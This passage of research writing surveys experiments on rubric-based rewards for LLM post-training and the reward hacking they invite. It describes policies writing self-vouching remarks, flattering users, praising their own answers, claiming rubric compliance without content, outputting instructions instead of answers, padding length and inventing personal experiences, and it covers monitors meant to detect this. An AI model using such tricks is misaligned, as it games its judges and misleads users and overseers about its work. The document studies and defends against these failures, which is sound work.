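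On HealthBench, the policy trained with the plain judge beat the one trained with specific rubrics by 3.0 points, even though HealthBench itself uses specific rubrics. The policy trained with reference answers scored 5.7 points higher still. In Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench-1k experiment, however, a specific rubric beat both a plain rating and a reference rating.

The disagreement has several plausible causes. Gunjal and colleagues trained on HealthBench's own prompts, so their rubrics addressed the same kind of question as the test. Their judge also gave one score after reading the rubric, while *ARES* adds up criterion scores. About a quarter of the *ARES* criteria carry negative weights, which judges often misapply. Qwen3-32B may also be better than GPT-4o-mini at rating answers without a rubric. Neither team varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matter.

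The IFEval results are stronger evidence for specific criteria. IFEval sets explicit requirements on features such as format, length and keywords. A reward for resembling a reference answer does little to encourage meeting such requirements, and the policy trained on it scored 10.5. A model that Li, Bao and colleagues had only given more pre-training on the source documents scored 39.4. A rubric written for each question can include that question's formatting rules, which a judge asked to rate overall quality may ignore.

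### Little difference between itemised and overall scores

In *MatrixReward*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared more than a dozen ways of turning a judge's verdicts into rewards. They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,560 prompts for 480 steps, with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge, and averaged the results over four tests.

Ordinary GRPO, with one overall score per answer, reached 54.8, and GDPO, which rescales each dimension's score separately before combining them, reached 55.6. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the starting model, both methods scored 38.3. According to the paper's main text, all these methods used the rubrics, but the appendix describes ordinary GRPO's reward only as a single holistic score. The judge giving that score may therefore have read the rubric. If so, this comparison tests the effect of itemising, not the value of having criteria.

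Asking the judge to compare answers had a much larger effect. Two methods that rewarded answers for winning overall comparisons averaged 61.5 and 61.8. Itemising did slightly worse in this case: comparing the answers on each criterion and taking a weighted average of the win rates gave 59.8. The full MatrixReward method combined the same comparisons in a more elaborate way and reached 63.0.

The team also tested whether the judge needs a separate call for each criterion. When the judge returned all its verdicts on a pair of answers in one call, it used 74% fewer tokens and the average fell from 63.0 to 62.2. Separate calls may help a little, but a gap of 0.8 points could be noise.

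### Tests that resemble the reward

Policies in these experiments often do best on tests scored in a similar way to their reward. Checklist training added 6.0 points on InFoBench, which counts the requirements an answer meets, and 2.7 on AlpacaEval, which compares whole answers. Gu and colleagues' rubric policy scored highest on tests with rubrics but was behind on GPQA-Diamond and PubMedQA.

Rewards based on comparisons follow the same pattern. The full MatrixReward policy beat the ordinary GRPO policy by 21.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 8.2 on Arena-Hard, both of which compare a model's answers with another model's. On WildBench and WritingBench, its lead was only 1.7 points. Resemblance between reward and test doesn't guarantee a win, though, as the poor HealthBench result for specific rubrics in *ARES* shows.

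Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, so answers that meet more of them are probably better in some respects. But a rubric-based test can miss the same problems as a rubric-based reward, such as clutter that no criterion penalises. A model can therefore lead on HealthBench because its answers have improved in some ways, even if they have also become less readable or relevant.

The judge is a second source of overlap between training and testing. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o-mini provided the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers. Shen, Liu and colleagues also used one judge for both. If a policy has learned a phrasing that makes the judge accept unmet criteria, the same phrasing can raise its test score. Using the same judge for every policy doesn't make the comparison fair, because rubric-trained policies, unlike those trained on plain ratings, were trained to meet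 written criteria as that judge interprets them.

GPQA-Diamond mostly avoids this problem because its questions have fixed answers. The 7% relative gain on it is modest, but it's better evidence of improved ability than a larger gain on HealthBench. Gunjal and colleagues averaged ten evaluations with the answer options in different orders, so their confidence intervals reflect that variation but not the variation between training runs.

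The size of the rubric's advantage can also depend on the judge. In another set of Gunjal and colleagues' medical runs, the rubric-guided holistic score beat the plain rating by 2.6 points with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and by 0.8, 0.1 and 4.7 points with Qwen judges of 32, 14 and 7 billion parameters. The advantage was largest with the smallest Qwen judge, as theory would predict, but it was nearly zero with the middle-sized one.

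In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Gunjal and colleagues' medical and scientific data with five different judges. The choice of judge alone made the scores vary substantially, so a lead of a point or two with a single judge is weak evidence that one kind of reward is better.

### Comparisons without an overall judge

Several other papers report good results from rubric training but don't compare it with training on a plain overall rating. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) introduced criteria one at a time and had the judge compare answers on each. Professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to those of the untrained model 70.5% of the time, but they didn't judge stories from any other trained model.

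Their automatic tests compare different rubric rewards. On HealthBench, 13 general criteria introduced in this way improved the score by 14.6%, compared with 13.5% for rubrics specific to each question. This suggests that specific rubrics aren't always necessary, but it doesn't show how a judge giving one overall score would have done.

Yazdani and colleagues likewise compared ways of combining rubric verdicts. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a model to rewrite search queries. Their reward combined an expert rubric with a measure of search success, and they compared it with sparse rewards such as a binary hit or miss. Their reward varied within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for the binary one, so far more groups gave GRPO a training signal. An overall rating from 1 to 10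 might have provided much of the same benefit, because it can also distinguish between two failed attempts.

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, argue that scoring several criteria gives a model useful partial credit that a single holistic score doesn't. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on rubrics from scientific and technical documents, and it improved on four reasoning tests. The abstract compares the trained model only with the original, so the gains show that the rubric reward worked but not whether it worked better than a holistic one.

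### Higher scores and less hacking are different results

Chen and colleagues write in their survey that a rubric's decomposed structure itself makes it resistant to reward hacking. The final scores in these experiments can't establish that, because a test at the end of training gives only one measurement of quality.

The policy trained on the plain rating might have reached 30% halfway through training, then fallen to 23.9% as it learned to exploit the judge's ratings, which would be reward hacking. It might instead have never improved much because the ratings were too uninformative, which would not be reward hacking. The rubric policy's 35.9% is also ambiguous, because that policy could have peaked at 40% and declined while still finishing well ahead. Telling these cases apart requires measuring quality throughout training with judges the policy hasn't trained against, as Mahmoud and colleagues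 did.

The policy in the checklist experiment had less opportunity to exploit the judge than it would have had under GRPO. Viswanathan and colleagues sampled and scored all the answers before training, so the judge never scored any new kind of answer the policy learned to write. Their first checklist-trained models still sometimes wrote overviews instead of answers. To discourage this, they added the universal requirement to the checklists used for the published scores, so the reward included a holistic safeguard.

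## Hacking reported by teams that train with rubrics

Several teams that trained models on rubrics have described how their policies gamed the score and what they changed in response. These reports cover only hacking that somebody noticed and chose to publish, and most omit how often it happened. They show which tricks worked on real judges, but not whether rubrics made hacking more or less common, because none of the teams below trained a matching policy on a plain overall rating.

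### Answers that vouch for themselves

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues at Meta, 2025) describes training Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. A fine-tuned model wrote a rubric for each prompt, and a judge marked each criterion yes or no. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it met all the criteria and 0 otherwise. In early runs, the policy began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into accepting answers that didn't follow them.

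In one example, a user asked for up to five jokes about the numbers 1 to 10 for a kindergarten class. After each joke, the policy added a bracketed note listing the requirements the joke met. It then announced a revision to the second joke and wrote out the whole set again, more than once.

The team made two fixes. First, they trained the judge to match experts' verdicts, using about 5,000 prompts for imitation and 14,000 for reinforcement learning. Its agreement with people, measured by an F1 score that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723. Second, they added two criteria to every rubric. The response should be clean, without "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and complete, without breaking off in the last sentence.

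He et al. write that the added criteria fully solved the problem, but they support this only with a qualitative comparison and a sample pair of answers. They don't count how often the remarks appeared before and after. The policy's average score on their own benchmark rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, but that gain comes from the whole training method.

Removing the remarks also didn't guarantee a correct answer. Another prompt asked for an invitation to a dragon-themed birthday party, with only five exclamation marks and a first paragraph of about 50 words. A policy trained with the original judge wrote the invitation, miscounted its exclamation marks, and then rewrote the text repeatedly. The policy trained with the fine-tuned judge wrote one tidy invitation, but it has ten exclamation marks and only 34 words in its first paragraph.

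The two extra criteria matter more under the all-or-nothing reward than they would in a weighted sum, because an answer that fails either one gets no reward. With an additive score over ten equally weighted criteria, failing one would lose only a tenth of the reward, so an answer whose self-evaluation misled the judge on two other criteria would still gain more than it lost.

### Zero marks for flattery

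Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), from Ant Group and Zhejiang University, used such a veto directly in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. They built more than 10,000 rubrics and trained Rubicon-preview from Qwen3-30B-A3B on just over 5,000 examples. In early runs that focused on a few skills, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria without really improving.

The researchers found the problem by examining answers with abnormally high rewards and sorting them into recurring patterns. They then built a filter that gives an answer zero, whatever its other merits, if it opens with praise for the user's question or contains praise for the answer itself. "This is a great question" triggers the filter, but "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" doesn't, because it praises the field and not the question.

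Huang and colleagues say the filter prevented the sudden reward spikes that had made further training useless, so they could train for longer. They give no figures for this and don't report how many answers the filter rejected.

Searching the answers with the highest rewards is a sensible way to find exploits that raise the reward a lot, but it could easily miss one that adds a few points to most answers. The filter also checks only the first sentence for praise of the question, so it would miss a compliment in the second.

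One of the team's sample answers shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as hacking. When a user asked the starting model when it had felt most alive, it replied that it had no such moments and offered to help the user think about their own. Asked the same question, Rubicon-preview described the third day of a solo trek through the Swiss Alps. The style rubric printed in the paper rewards a plain, authentic-sounding narrative and treats any hint of artificiality as a serious failure, but it has no criterion against inventing a life. Huang and colleagues present the answer as a success in making the model sound more human, though a user who wanted a truthful reply would probably disagree.

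Rubicon-preview also got slightly worse at following exact instructions. Its average over seven tests of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following rose from 65.3 to 70.5, but its IFEval score fell from 83.6 to 81.7. A comparison in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also found gains on several open-ended tests, especially Arena-Hard-v2.0, and losses on IFEval and the similar IFBench.

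The choice of rubrics explains at least some of this. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy only on rubrics for creativity and empathy, its IFEval score fell by 5.9 points. When they trained one only on instruction-following rubrics, its score on a test of emotional intelligence fell by 2.2 points. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict such losses even without any gaming of the rubrics, if the rewarded and unrewarded qualities compete.

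### Kimi K2's rules for judging itself

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, wrote nearly the same two rules for its Kimi K2 model to try to eliminate reward hacking. An answer must not begin by complimenting the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is a good answer. K2 judged its own answers to creative writing and other open-ended tasks by comparing them in pairs, using these two rules alongside other rubrics. Some of those rubrics described general virtues such as clarity and relevance, and people wrote others for particular kinds of instruction.

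K2 could choose how to weigh these rubrics, so its reward was closer to a rubric-guided holistic comparison than to a weighted sum. Moonshot AI wanted the same rules, which suggests that flattery and self-praise can also sway a judge that compares whole answers. But this is weak evidence, because Moonshot AI describes neither the hacking it saw nor how well the rules worked.

Moonshot AI warns that K2 may sound more certain than it should, because the rules discourage phrases such as "this may not be accurate" and another rubric favours a single clear answer when a user asks for a choice. A rule against one way of gaming the judge can thus reward a different fault, in this case overconfidence, which may be worse than flattery in medicine.

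Its successor, Kimi K2.5, uses rubric-guided judges for more kinds of work, including coding and search. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), Moonshot AI uses several alternative rubrics suited to different tasks so that the policy can't adapt to a single set of preferences. The report doesn't measure how much this reduces hacking.

### Claims in place of content

*OPD Before RL* provides much better evidence because it measured how much of a policy's score came from empty claims. It used science questions with rubrics from Li and colleagues' collection. A 32-billion-parameter teacher model received each rubric and wrote answers intended to score as highly as possible. A smaller model learned to imitate these answers and was then trained with GRPO on verdicts from Qwen3-32B.

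One question asked for a derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, a standard result in statistical physics, for particles that must keep a minimum distance apart. The policy's answer said that it presented the derivation, that it was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric criteria, and the judge gave it full marks. A policy that had learned from the teacher in a different way gave actual formulas and scored 0.648.

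After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for telltale words and phrases flagged 3,082 of 4,096 answers, or 75%. The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers. This time they told it not to give credit for claims of correctness alone, and to quote the text that supported each criterion about content. The mean score of all 4,096 answers fell from 0.830 to 0.422. Since the unflagged answers kept their original scores, the flagged ones fell by an average of 0.54 each. The researchers then removed credit wherever the quotation was missing, was only a heading or merely asked for an answer, which lowered the overall mean to 0.404.

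The judge could therefore reject many of these claims when its instructions covered them. But the new instructions also required the judge to find quotations, so the warning about claims may not explain the whole drop. The quotation requirement may also have made the judge stricter with honest answers. The other policy's score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but this doesn't rule out extra strictness, because only 1.7% of its answers were flagged and graded again.

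The inflated scores also left GRPO with less to learn from, because all eight answers received full marks in 41.2% of groups.

The researchers suspect that the teacher's answers sometimes contained claims of compliance, which the smaller model copied and reinforcement learning then amplified. In its first stage, the other policy wrote its own text instead of imitating complete answers, and the teacher supplied probabilities for each next word.

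In a separate run, the team asked the teacher for a complete answer without telling it to maximise the score. The policy then learned a different trick, writing instructions for an answer instead of the answer itself. When a user asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote lines such as "Discuss the performance implications of defragmentation on SSDs" and scored 30 out of 30.

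By step 896, 42.6% of answers in this run had at least five bullet points beginning with commands like "Discuss" or "Provide". Some of these answers could be legitimate advice, but regrading the flagged answers cut the overall mean from 0.677 to 0.362. These outlines closely resemble the overviews that led Viswanathan and colleagues to add their universal requirement, although the two projects used different training algorithms and judges.

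At least one policy trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning did better. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded the answers to 500 held-out science questions under rules against unsupported claims. That policy, which has 7 billion parameters, scored 0.815, close to the 0.829 of the policy trained with the teacher's word probabilities. How severe the hacking is evidently depends on details such as the teacher's instructions, the length of training or the judge.

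A keyword search only finds tricks that somebody already suspects. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead had a stronger judge from another model family grade the policy's answers every 20 steps, alongside the training judge. A growing gap between their scores can reveal a problem before anyone has identified the trick. The gap won't necessarily reveal faults that the rubric leaves out, which Mahmoud and colleagues studied separately.

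### Correcting HealthBench for length

Length is harder to classify as hacking, because a longer answer may be better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) states that developers can use length to raise HealthBench scores without making answers safer or more useful, so OpenAI began reporting length-adjusted scores.

To set the size of the adjustment, it ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and estimated how much scores rose with length. For a model whose answers have a mean length of L characters, the adjusted score is

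adjusted score = raw score − p(L − 2,000)/500.

The penalty p is 2.99 points for HealthBench, 3.92 for its HealthBench Hard subset, and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, which covers tasks for clinicians. It is only 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus, where all five models in the card scored about 95. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points.

| Model | Raw HealthBench score | Mean length (characters) | Adjusted score |
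|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |

The adjustment moves GPT-5.1 from first place to last. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.5 leads both before and after the adjustment, with a raw score of 57.2 and an adjusted score of 51.8.

Later models' HealthBench scores have also been adjusted for length. The benchmark tracker LLM Reference lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 33.1 on HealthBench Hard, up from a raw score of 31.1, because its answers averaged only 1,751 characters. The software company Vellum also gives length-adjusted HealthBench Professional scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable models in its comparison of GPT-6 Astra.

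OpenAI changed how it evaluates models, but the GPT-5.5 card doesn't report that any model learned to pad its answers through rubric training. The length adjustment is crude, because it subtracts the same number of points for 500 characters of necessary warnings as for 500 characters of padding. If a developer used the adjusted HealthBench score as a reward, adding 500 characters would increase the reward only if it raised the raw score by more than 2.99 points. This would discourage trivial additions, but the policy might also leave out a useful detail that the rubric gives little weight.

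Gunjal and colleagues' 2025 HealthBench results predate the adjustment, so longer answers could account for some of the lead that policies trained with rubrics had over the policy trained on plain ratings.

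## Score and quality measured side by side during training

A growing gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge is a sign that the policy is hacking its reward. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this gap in unusual detail for rubric rewards.

### A cheap judge, a better judge and a panel

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, using rubrics from Li and colleagues' collection. In each subject, GPT-4o-mini judged one policy during training and gpt-oss-120B judged another, with all other settings the same. Every 25 steps, three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policies' answers to 300 test prompts. These grades were never used as rewards.

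Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts, while gpt-oss-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini's mistakes were mostly generous, which is usually the more harmful kind in training. In science, it marked a criterion as met when the panel did not in 19.8% of all verdicts, and marked one as unmet when the panel considered it met in 4.4%.

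The panel used the same rubrics and additive formula as the training judge, so any gap between their scores came from how they applied the criteria. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the medical policy's training score rose sharply. The panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. In science, the panel's score rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and ended at 0.35.

HealthBench scores, which GPT-4.1 graded, followed a similar course. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7, losing about a fifth of its gain. The one trained with gpt-oss-120B reached 31.9 and stayed close to it. The baseline runs in *Rubric Dropout* also rose and then fell under a stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-judge policy was over-optimised on these measures but remained better than the model it started from, so it doesn't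 count as reward hacking under the stricter definition in *Correlated Proxies*.

### How much of the new credit is false

To measure what the policy was learning at each stage, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge accepted at one checkpoint but had rejected at the previous one. They defined the exploitation rate as

(weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

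If the training judge newly credits criteria worth 10, 6 and 4 points, and the whole panel rejects the 6-point criterion, the exploitation rate is 6/20, or 30%.

| Subject | GPT-4o-mini as training judge | gpt-oss-120B as training judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the weak-judge medical run, about two-thirds of the new credit was for criteria that no panel member thought the answer met. In repeat runs with larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, this rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

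Requiring all three panel members to reject a criterion makes the measure conservative, but the judge's random errors could inflate it. These errors produce many changes of verdict, and as real progress slows, they make up a larger share of the new credit even if the policy isn't getting any better at exploiting the judge. This can't be the whole explanation, because the number of false credits also grew during training.

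To check the panel's accuracy, Mahmoud and colleagues compared its judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 pass/fail verdicts in each subject. They used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights passes and fails equally.

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Panel members | 79.7 to 80.9 | 79.4 to 81.3 |

The experts therefore give some reason to trust the panel over GPT-4o-mini, but almost none to trust it over gpt-oss-120B. An expert might have allowed some of the 15% to 28% of new credit that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs.

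### Three kinds of judging error

GPT-5.4 described why the training judge had gone wrong in each case of false credit, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups. Mahmoud and colleagues' published examples leave out the subject matter, but in answers to the parent whose baby has a fever, the errors might look like this:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0% of cases).** The criterion requires the answer to ask for the baby's age and temperature. The answer asks only for the age, and the judge accepts it.
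- **Treating something implied as stated (34.6%).** The criterion requires advice to seek urgent care if the baby is under three months old. The answer says only that fevers are more worrying in young babies, and the judge fills in the advice.
- **Matching the topic instead of the claim (29.4%).** The criterion requires a warning against aspirin. The answer says to be careful with medicines.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120B, but the proportions of each error type were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. The policies seem to have produced more and more near misses, unlike the policy in *OPD Before RL* that learned to announce that it had met the rubric. However, GPT-5.4 was told to describe only the logic of each mistake and ignore the content, so if a particular phrase had been swaying the judge, this classification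 could easily have hidden it.

Using a better judge helped a great deal here, but it may not always do so. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small policies on Gunjal and colleagues' medical and scientific data. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter judge with gpt-oss-20B raised one policy's scores by 1.2 to 3.2 points on four tests, but changed the other's by less than a point. When gpt-oss-20B rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of answering true or false, its judgements became less accurate. The resulting policies still did better in seven of eight comparisons, probably because the finer scale produced fewer ties between answers.

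### Detecting the peak without a second judge

Having three frontier models grade every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues proposed a diagnostic, the self-internalization gap, that is computed from the policy's own probabilities alone.

At each checkpoint, the policy receives the rubric along with the prompt and writes ten answers. The researchers then calculate how probable those same answers are under the policy with the rubric present and with it removed:

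gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it).

The gap is normally negative, because answers written to follow a rubric are more probable when the rubric is present. If the averages are −1.2 without it and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's ordinary answers become more like those it would write if given the rubric.

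This works only if the answers written with the rubric are good, at least by the rubric's standard, and they were. Even the untrained medical policy scored 0.75 with the panel when given the rubric, while the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini never scored above 0.38 without the rubric. The scores with the rubric also stayed high throughout training, so the gap didn't shrink merely because the answers written with it got worse.

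Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the gap stalled or reversed partway through training, but the training score showed no sign that training should stop. Stopping on time made little difference, though. In medical runs with three sizes of policy, choosing the checkpoint with the best training score lost between 0.45% and 1.81% of the panel's score, compared with at most 0.13% when choosing by the gap.

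The gap measures progress towards the rubric, so it doesn't measure anything the rubric leaves out. At the end of the medical run with gpt-oss-120B, the gap was still improving, but judges who hadn't seen the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### Better rubric scores, worse answers

That preference is the second main finding. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the stronger judge and compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. Frontier judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The rubric-free judges also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7:

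| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained policy improved only on completeness. Its overall quality fell in all four main runs, though less with the better training judge, gpt-oss-120B. In medicine, quality fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with gpt-oss-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points respectively. Even in the science run with gpt-oss-120B, where quality fell least, the trained policy beat the untrained model in only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons.

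The makeup of the rubrics is a plausible explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

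The gains also differed among the presence criteria. The share of safety disclaimers that the policy included, such as advice to consult a doctor, rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The share of specific factual assertions, which had about half of the total weight, rose from 21.1% to 33.7%. Disclaimers had 8.4% of the weight but produced about a fifth of the increase in the rubric score. This fits the prediction that a policy will learn the easy items first.

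Mahmoud and colleagues describe these patterns as correlations because they didn't train a policy on rebalanced rubrics. The additive formula might also be a cause, since points for easy items can offset failures on important ones even when the rubric lists everything.

### Whether to believe the rubric-free judges

The rubric-free judges are holistic, and the biases of holistic judges are one of the main reasons for using rubrics. If those biases explain why the judges found the trained policy worse, it may not be worse.

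Judges tend to prefer longer answers, and this best-known bias would have favoured the trained policy. But their prompt required these judges to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. "Rubric-free" therefore means that the judges had criteria but no rubric for the particular question. The scale for factual correctness also counts errors. An answer with one or two errors gets 5, and an answer with five or more gets 1, so a long answer can score worse than a short one even if the same proportion of its claims is true.

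Counts of factual claims give a partial check on quality. For 200 prompts at eight checkpoints, Mahmoud and colleagues compared each prompt's answers over time, so that differences in difficulty between prompts couldn't distort the result. Answers that met more presence criteria made more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the proportion of incorrect claims was no higher (−0.01). A patient would read more false statements in the longer answers, along with more true ones. The extra false statements are a real drawback in medicine, but the counts don't show which answer the patient should prefer.

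The comparison with experts doesn't settle the question either. The experts marked individual criteria in answers from GPT-4 models, so the comparison tests only whether the panel can apply a rubric. Nobody asked doctors to choose between answers from the trained and untrained policies, which would have been the most direct test of the second finding.

The rubric and the rubric-free judges disagreed much less on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria. Among prompts with a clear winner under both methods, the rubric favoured the trained policy while the rubric-free judges favoured the untrained model 33% of the time, compared with 70% on the original test prompts. Overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. HealthBench gives absence criteria more weight (22.5%), which might explain the difference, but the answers there also grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. The policy was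 trained on the model-written rubrics, so this doesn't show that training on physicians' rubrics would be safer.

Over the same period, the policy's HealthBench score rose 9.6 points, from 21.2 to 30.8. OpenAI's length adjustment, which subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 extra characters, would remove about 8.2 of those points. OpenAI estimated that penalty from its own models, so the calculation is rough, but it suggests that extra length could account for most of the gain.

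There is therefore strong evidence that the trained policy's answers were bloated, but weaker evidence that they were worse overall, though all three rubric-free judges agreed that they were. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each policy only once and trained none on an overall rating.

### Planting a known bias

A panel of judges may share the training judge's blind spots, and in an ordinary run nobody knows in advance which bias the policy will exploit. Wang and colleagues dealt with the second problem by adding a bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

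reward = clean rubric score + 0.5b,

where b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The clean score is simply the ordinary judge's rubric score without the bonus, so it can still contain that judge's own biases. When two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by hand, their scores differed from the clean score by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

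Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on medical conversations from HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following tasks. In each run, the bonus rewarded one of four features: particular words or phrases, a warm closing remark, praise for the answer itself, or a fixed three-part layout.

They dated the onset of hacking to the first step that met two conditions. The average bonus had to reach about 0.1, which happens when a fifth of the answers have the feature. The feature also had to appear in enough of the highest-scoring answers. Because any exact thresholds would be arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations of them and took the most common onset.

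| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part layout | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |
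| VerInstruct | Warm closing | No hacking | – |
| HealthBench | Three-part layout | No hacking | – |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means that it was more common in good ones. Wang and colleagues argue that a bias emerges sooner in training if the feature tends to appear in good answers, because rewarding those answers also reinforces the feature. Within each task, the order of onsets fits this explanation. The fit is looser across tasks, since the use of particular words on VerInstruct had the highest ratio but only the third-earliest onset. Onset also depends on the size of the bonus. For the use of particular words on HealthBench, it came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0.

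Wang and colleagues suspect that in the two runs without hacking, the feature was too rare for the policy to discover. GRPO can reinforce only what appears in the sampled answers, and few replies to a formatting instruction end with good wishes. A judge can therefore have a serious bias that does no harm in a short run but that the policy might discover in a longer one.

A bias that the policy took longer to exploit could lower quality more than one it exploited early. Ordinary rubric training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for particular words, the final score was 44.4, and with a bonus for warm closings it was 43.2, both slightly above the starting score. The policy took nearly seven times as long to exploit a bonus for self-praise as the one for warm closings, but its final score was 36.1, well below where it started.

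Wang and colleagues also tested whether a language model could find when the hacking began from training logs that showed the total reward but not the bonus. Their best agent, which could choose which steps to inspect and run its own analyses, was off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors, which read three answers at each of 16 fixed steps, detected no hacking in three of the six runs.

CHERRL shows that a policy can learn to exploit a bias in a rubric judge, but it can't show whether itemising makes this harder. The bonus for self-praise is added separately from the rubric and equals half of full marks, whatever the verdicts on individual criteria. A real judge's bias towards self-praise would have to change those verdicts to affect the score, and it might change only the close ones.

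### The same measurement with overall scores

Studies of overall scores show the same rise and fall. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports it in a system that combined learned reward models with automatic checks. Retraining the reward model between rounds helps, but in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) the improvement levelled off after about three rounds and the problem remained.

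The closest counterpart to Mahmoud and colleagues' measurement is in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026). Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120B, which gave each answer one rating from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its ratings, then used those models as judges to train three policies. The judges' instructions covered general qualities such as accuracy and helpfulness but, in the main experiments, included no criteria specific to each prompt. Some judges gave the rating immediately, while others reasoned first.

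Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up hacking it. Most eventually received close to the maximum of 9 from their own judge, while the gold judge's rating rose and then fell. Larger judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, generally delayed the fall and raised the gold rating's peak. A penalty on KL divergence didn't prevent the hacking.

Liu and colleagues then gave the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric that the gold judge had written for each prompt. The judge still returned a single holistic rating. The rubric raised its agreement with the gold judge on fixed answers from 87.8 to 89.7 on a 100-point scale. For the same model without special training, agreement rose from 41.7 to 60.9. But the policies still hacked the judge in much the same way when it had the rubric. This is some of the most direct evidence on whether written criteria prevent hacking, and it suggests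 that they aren't enough by themselves. The team didn't test a judge that scored each criterion separately.

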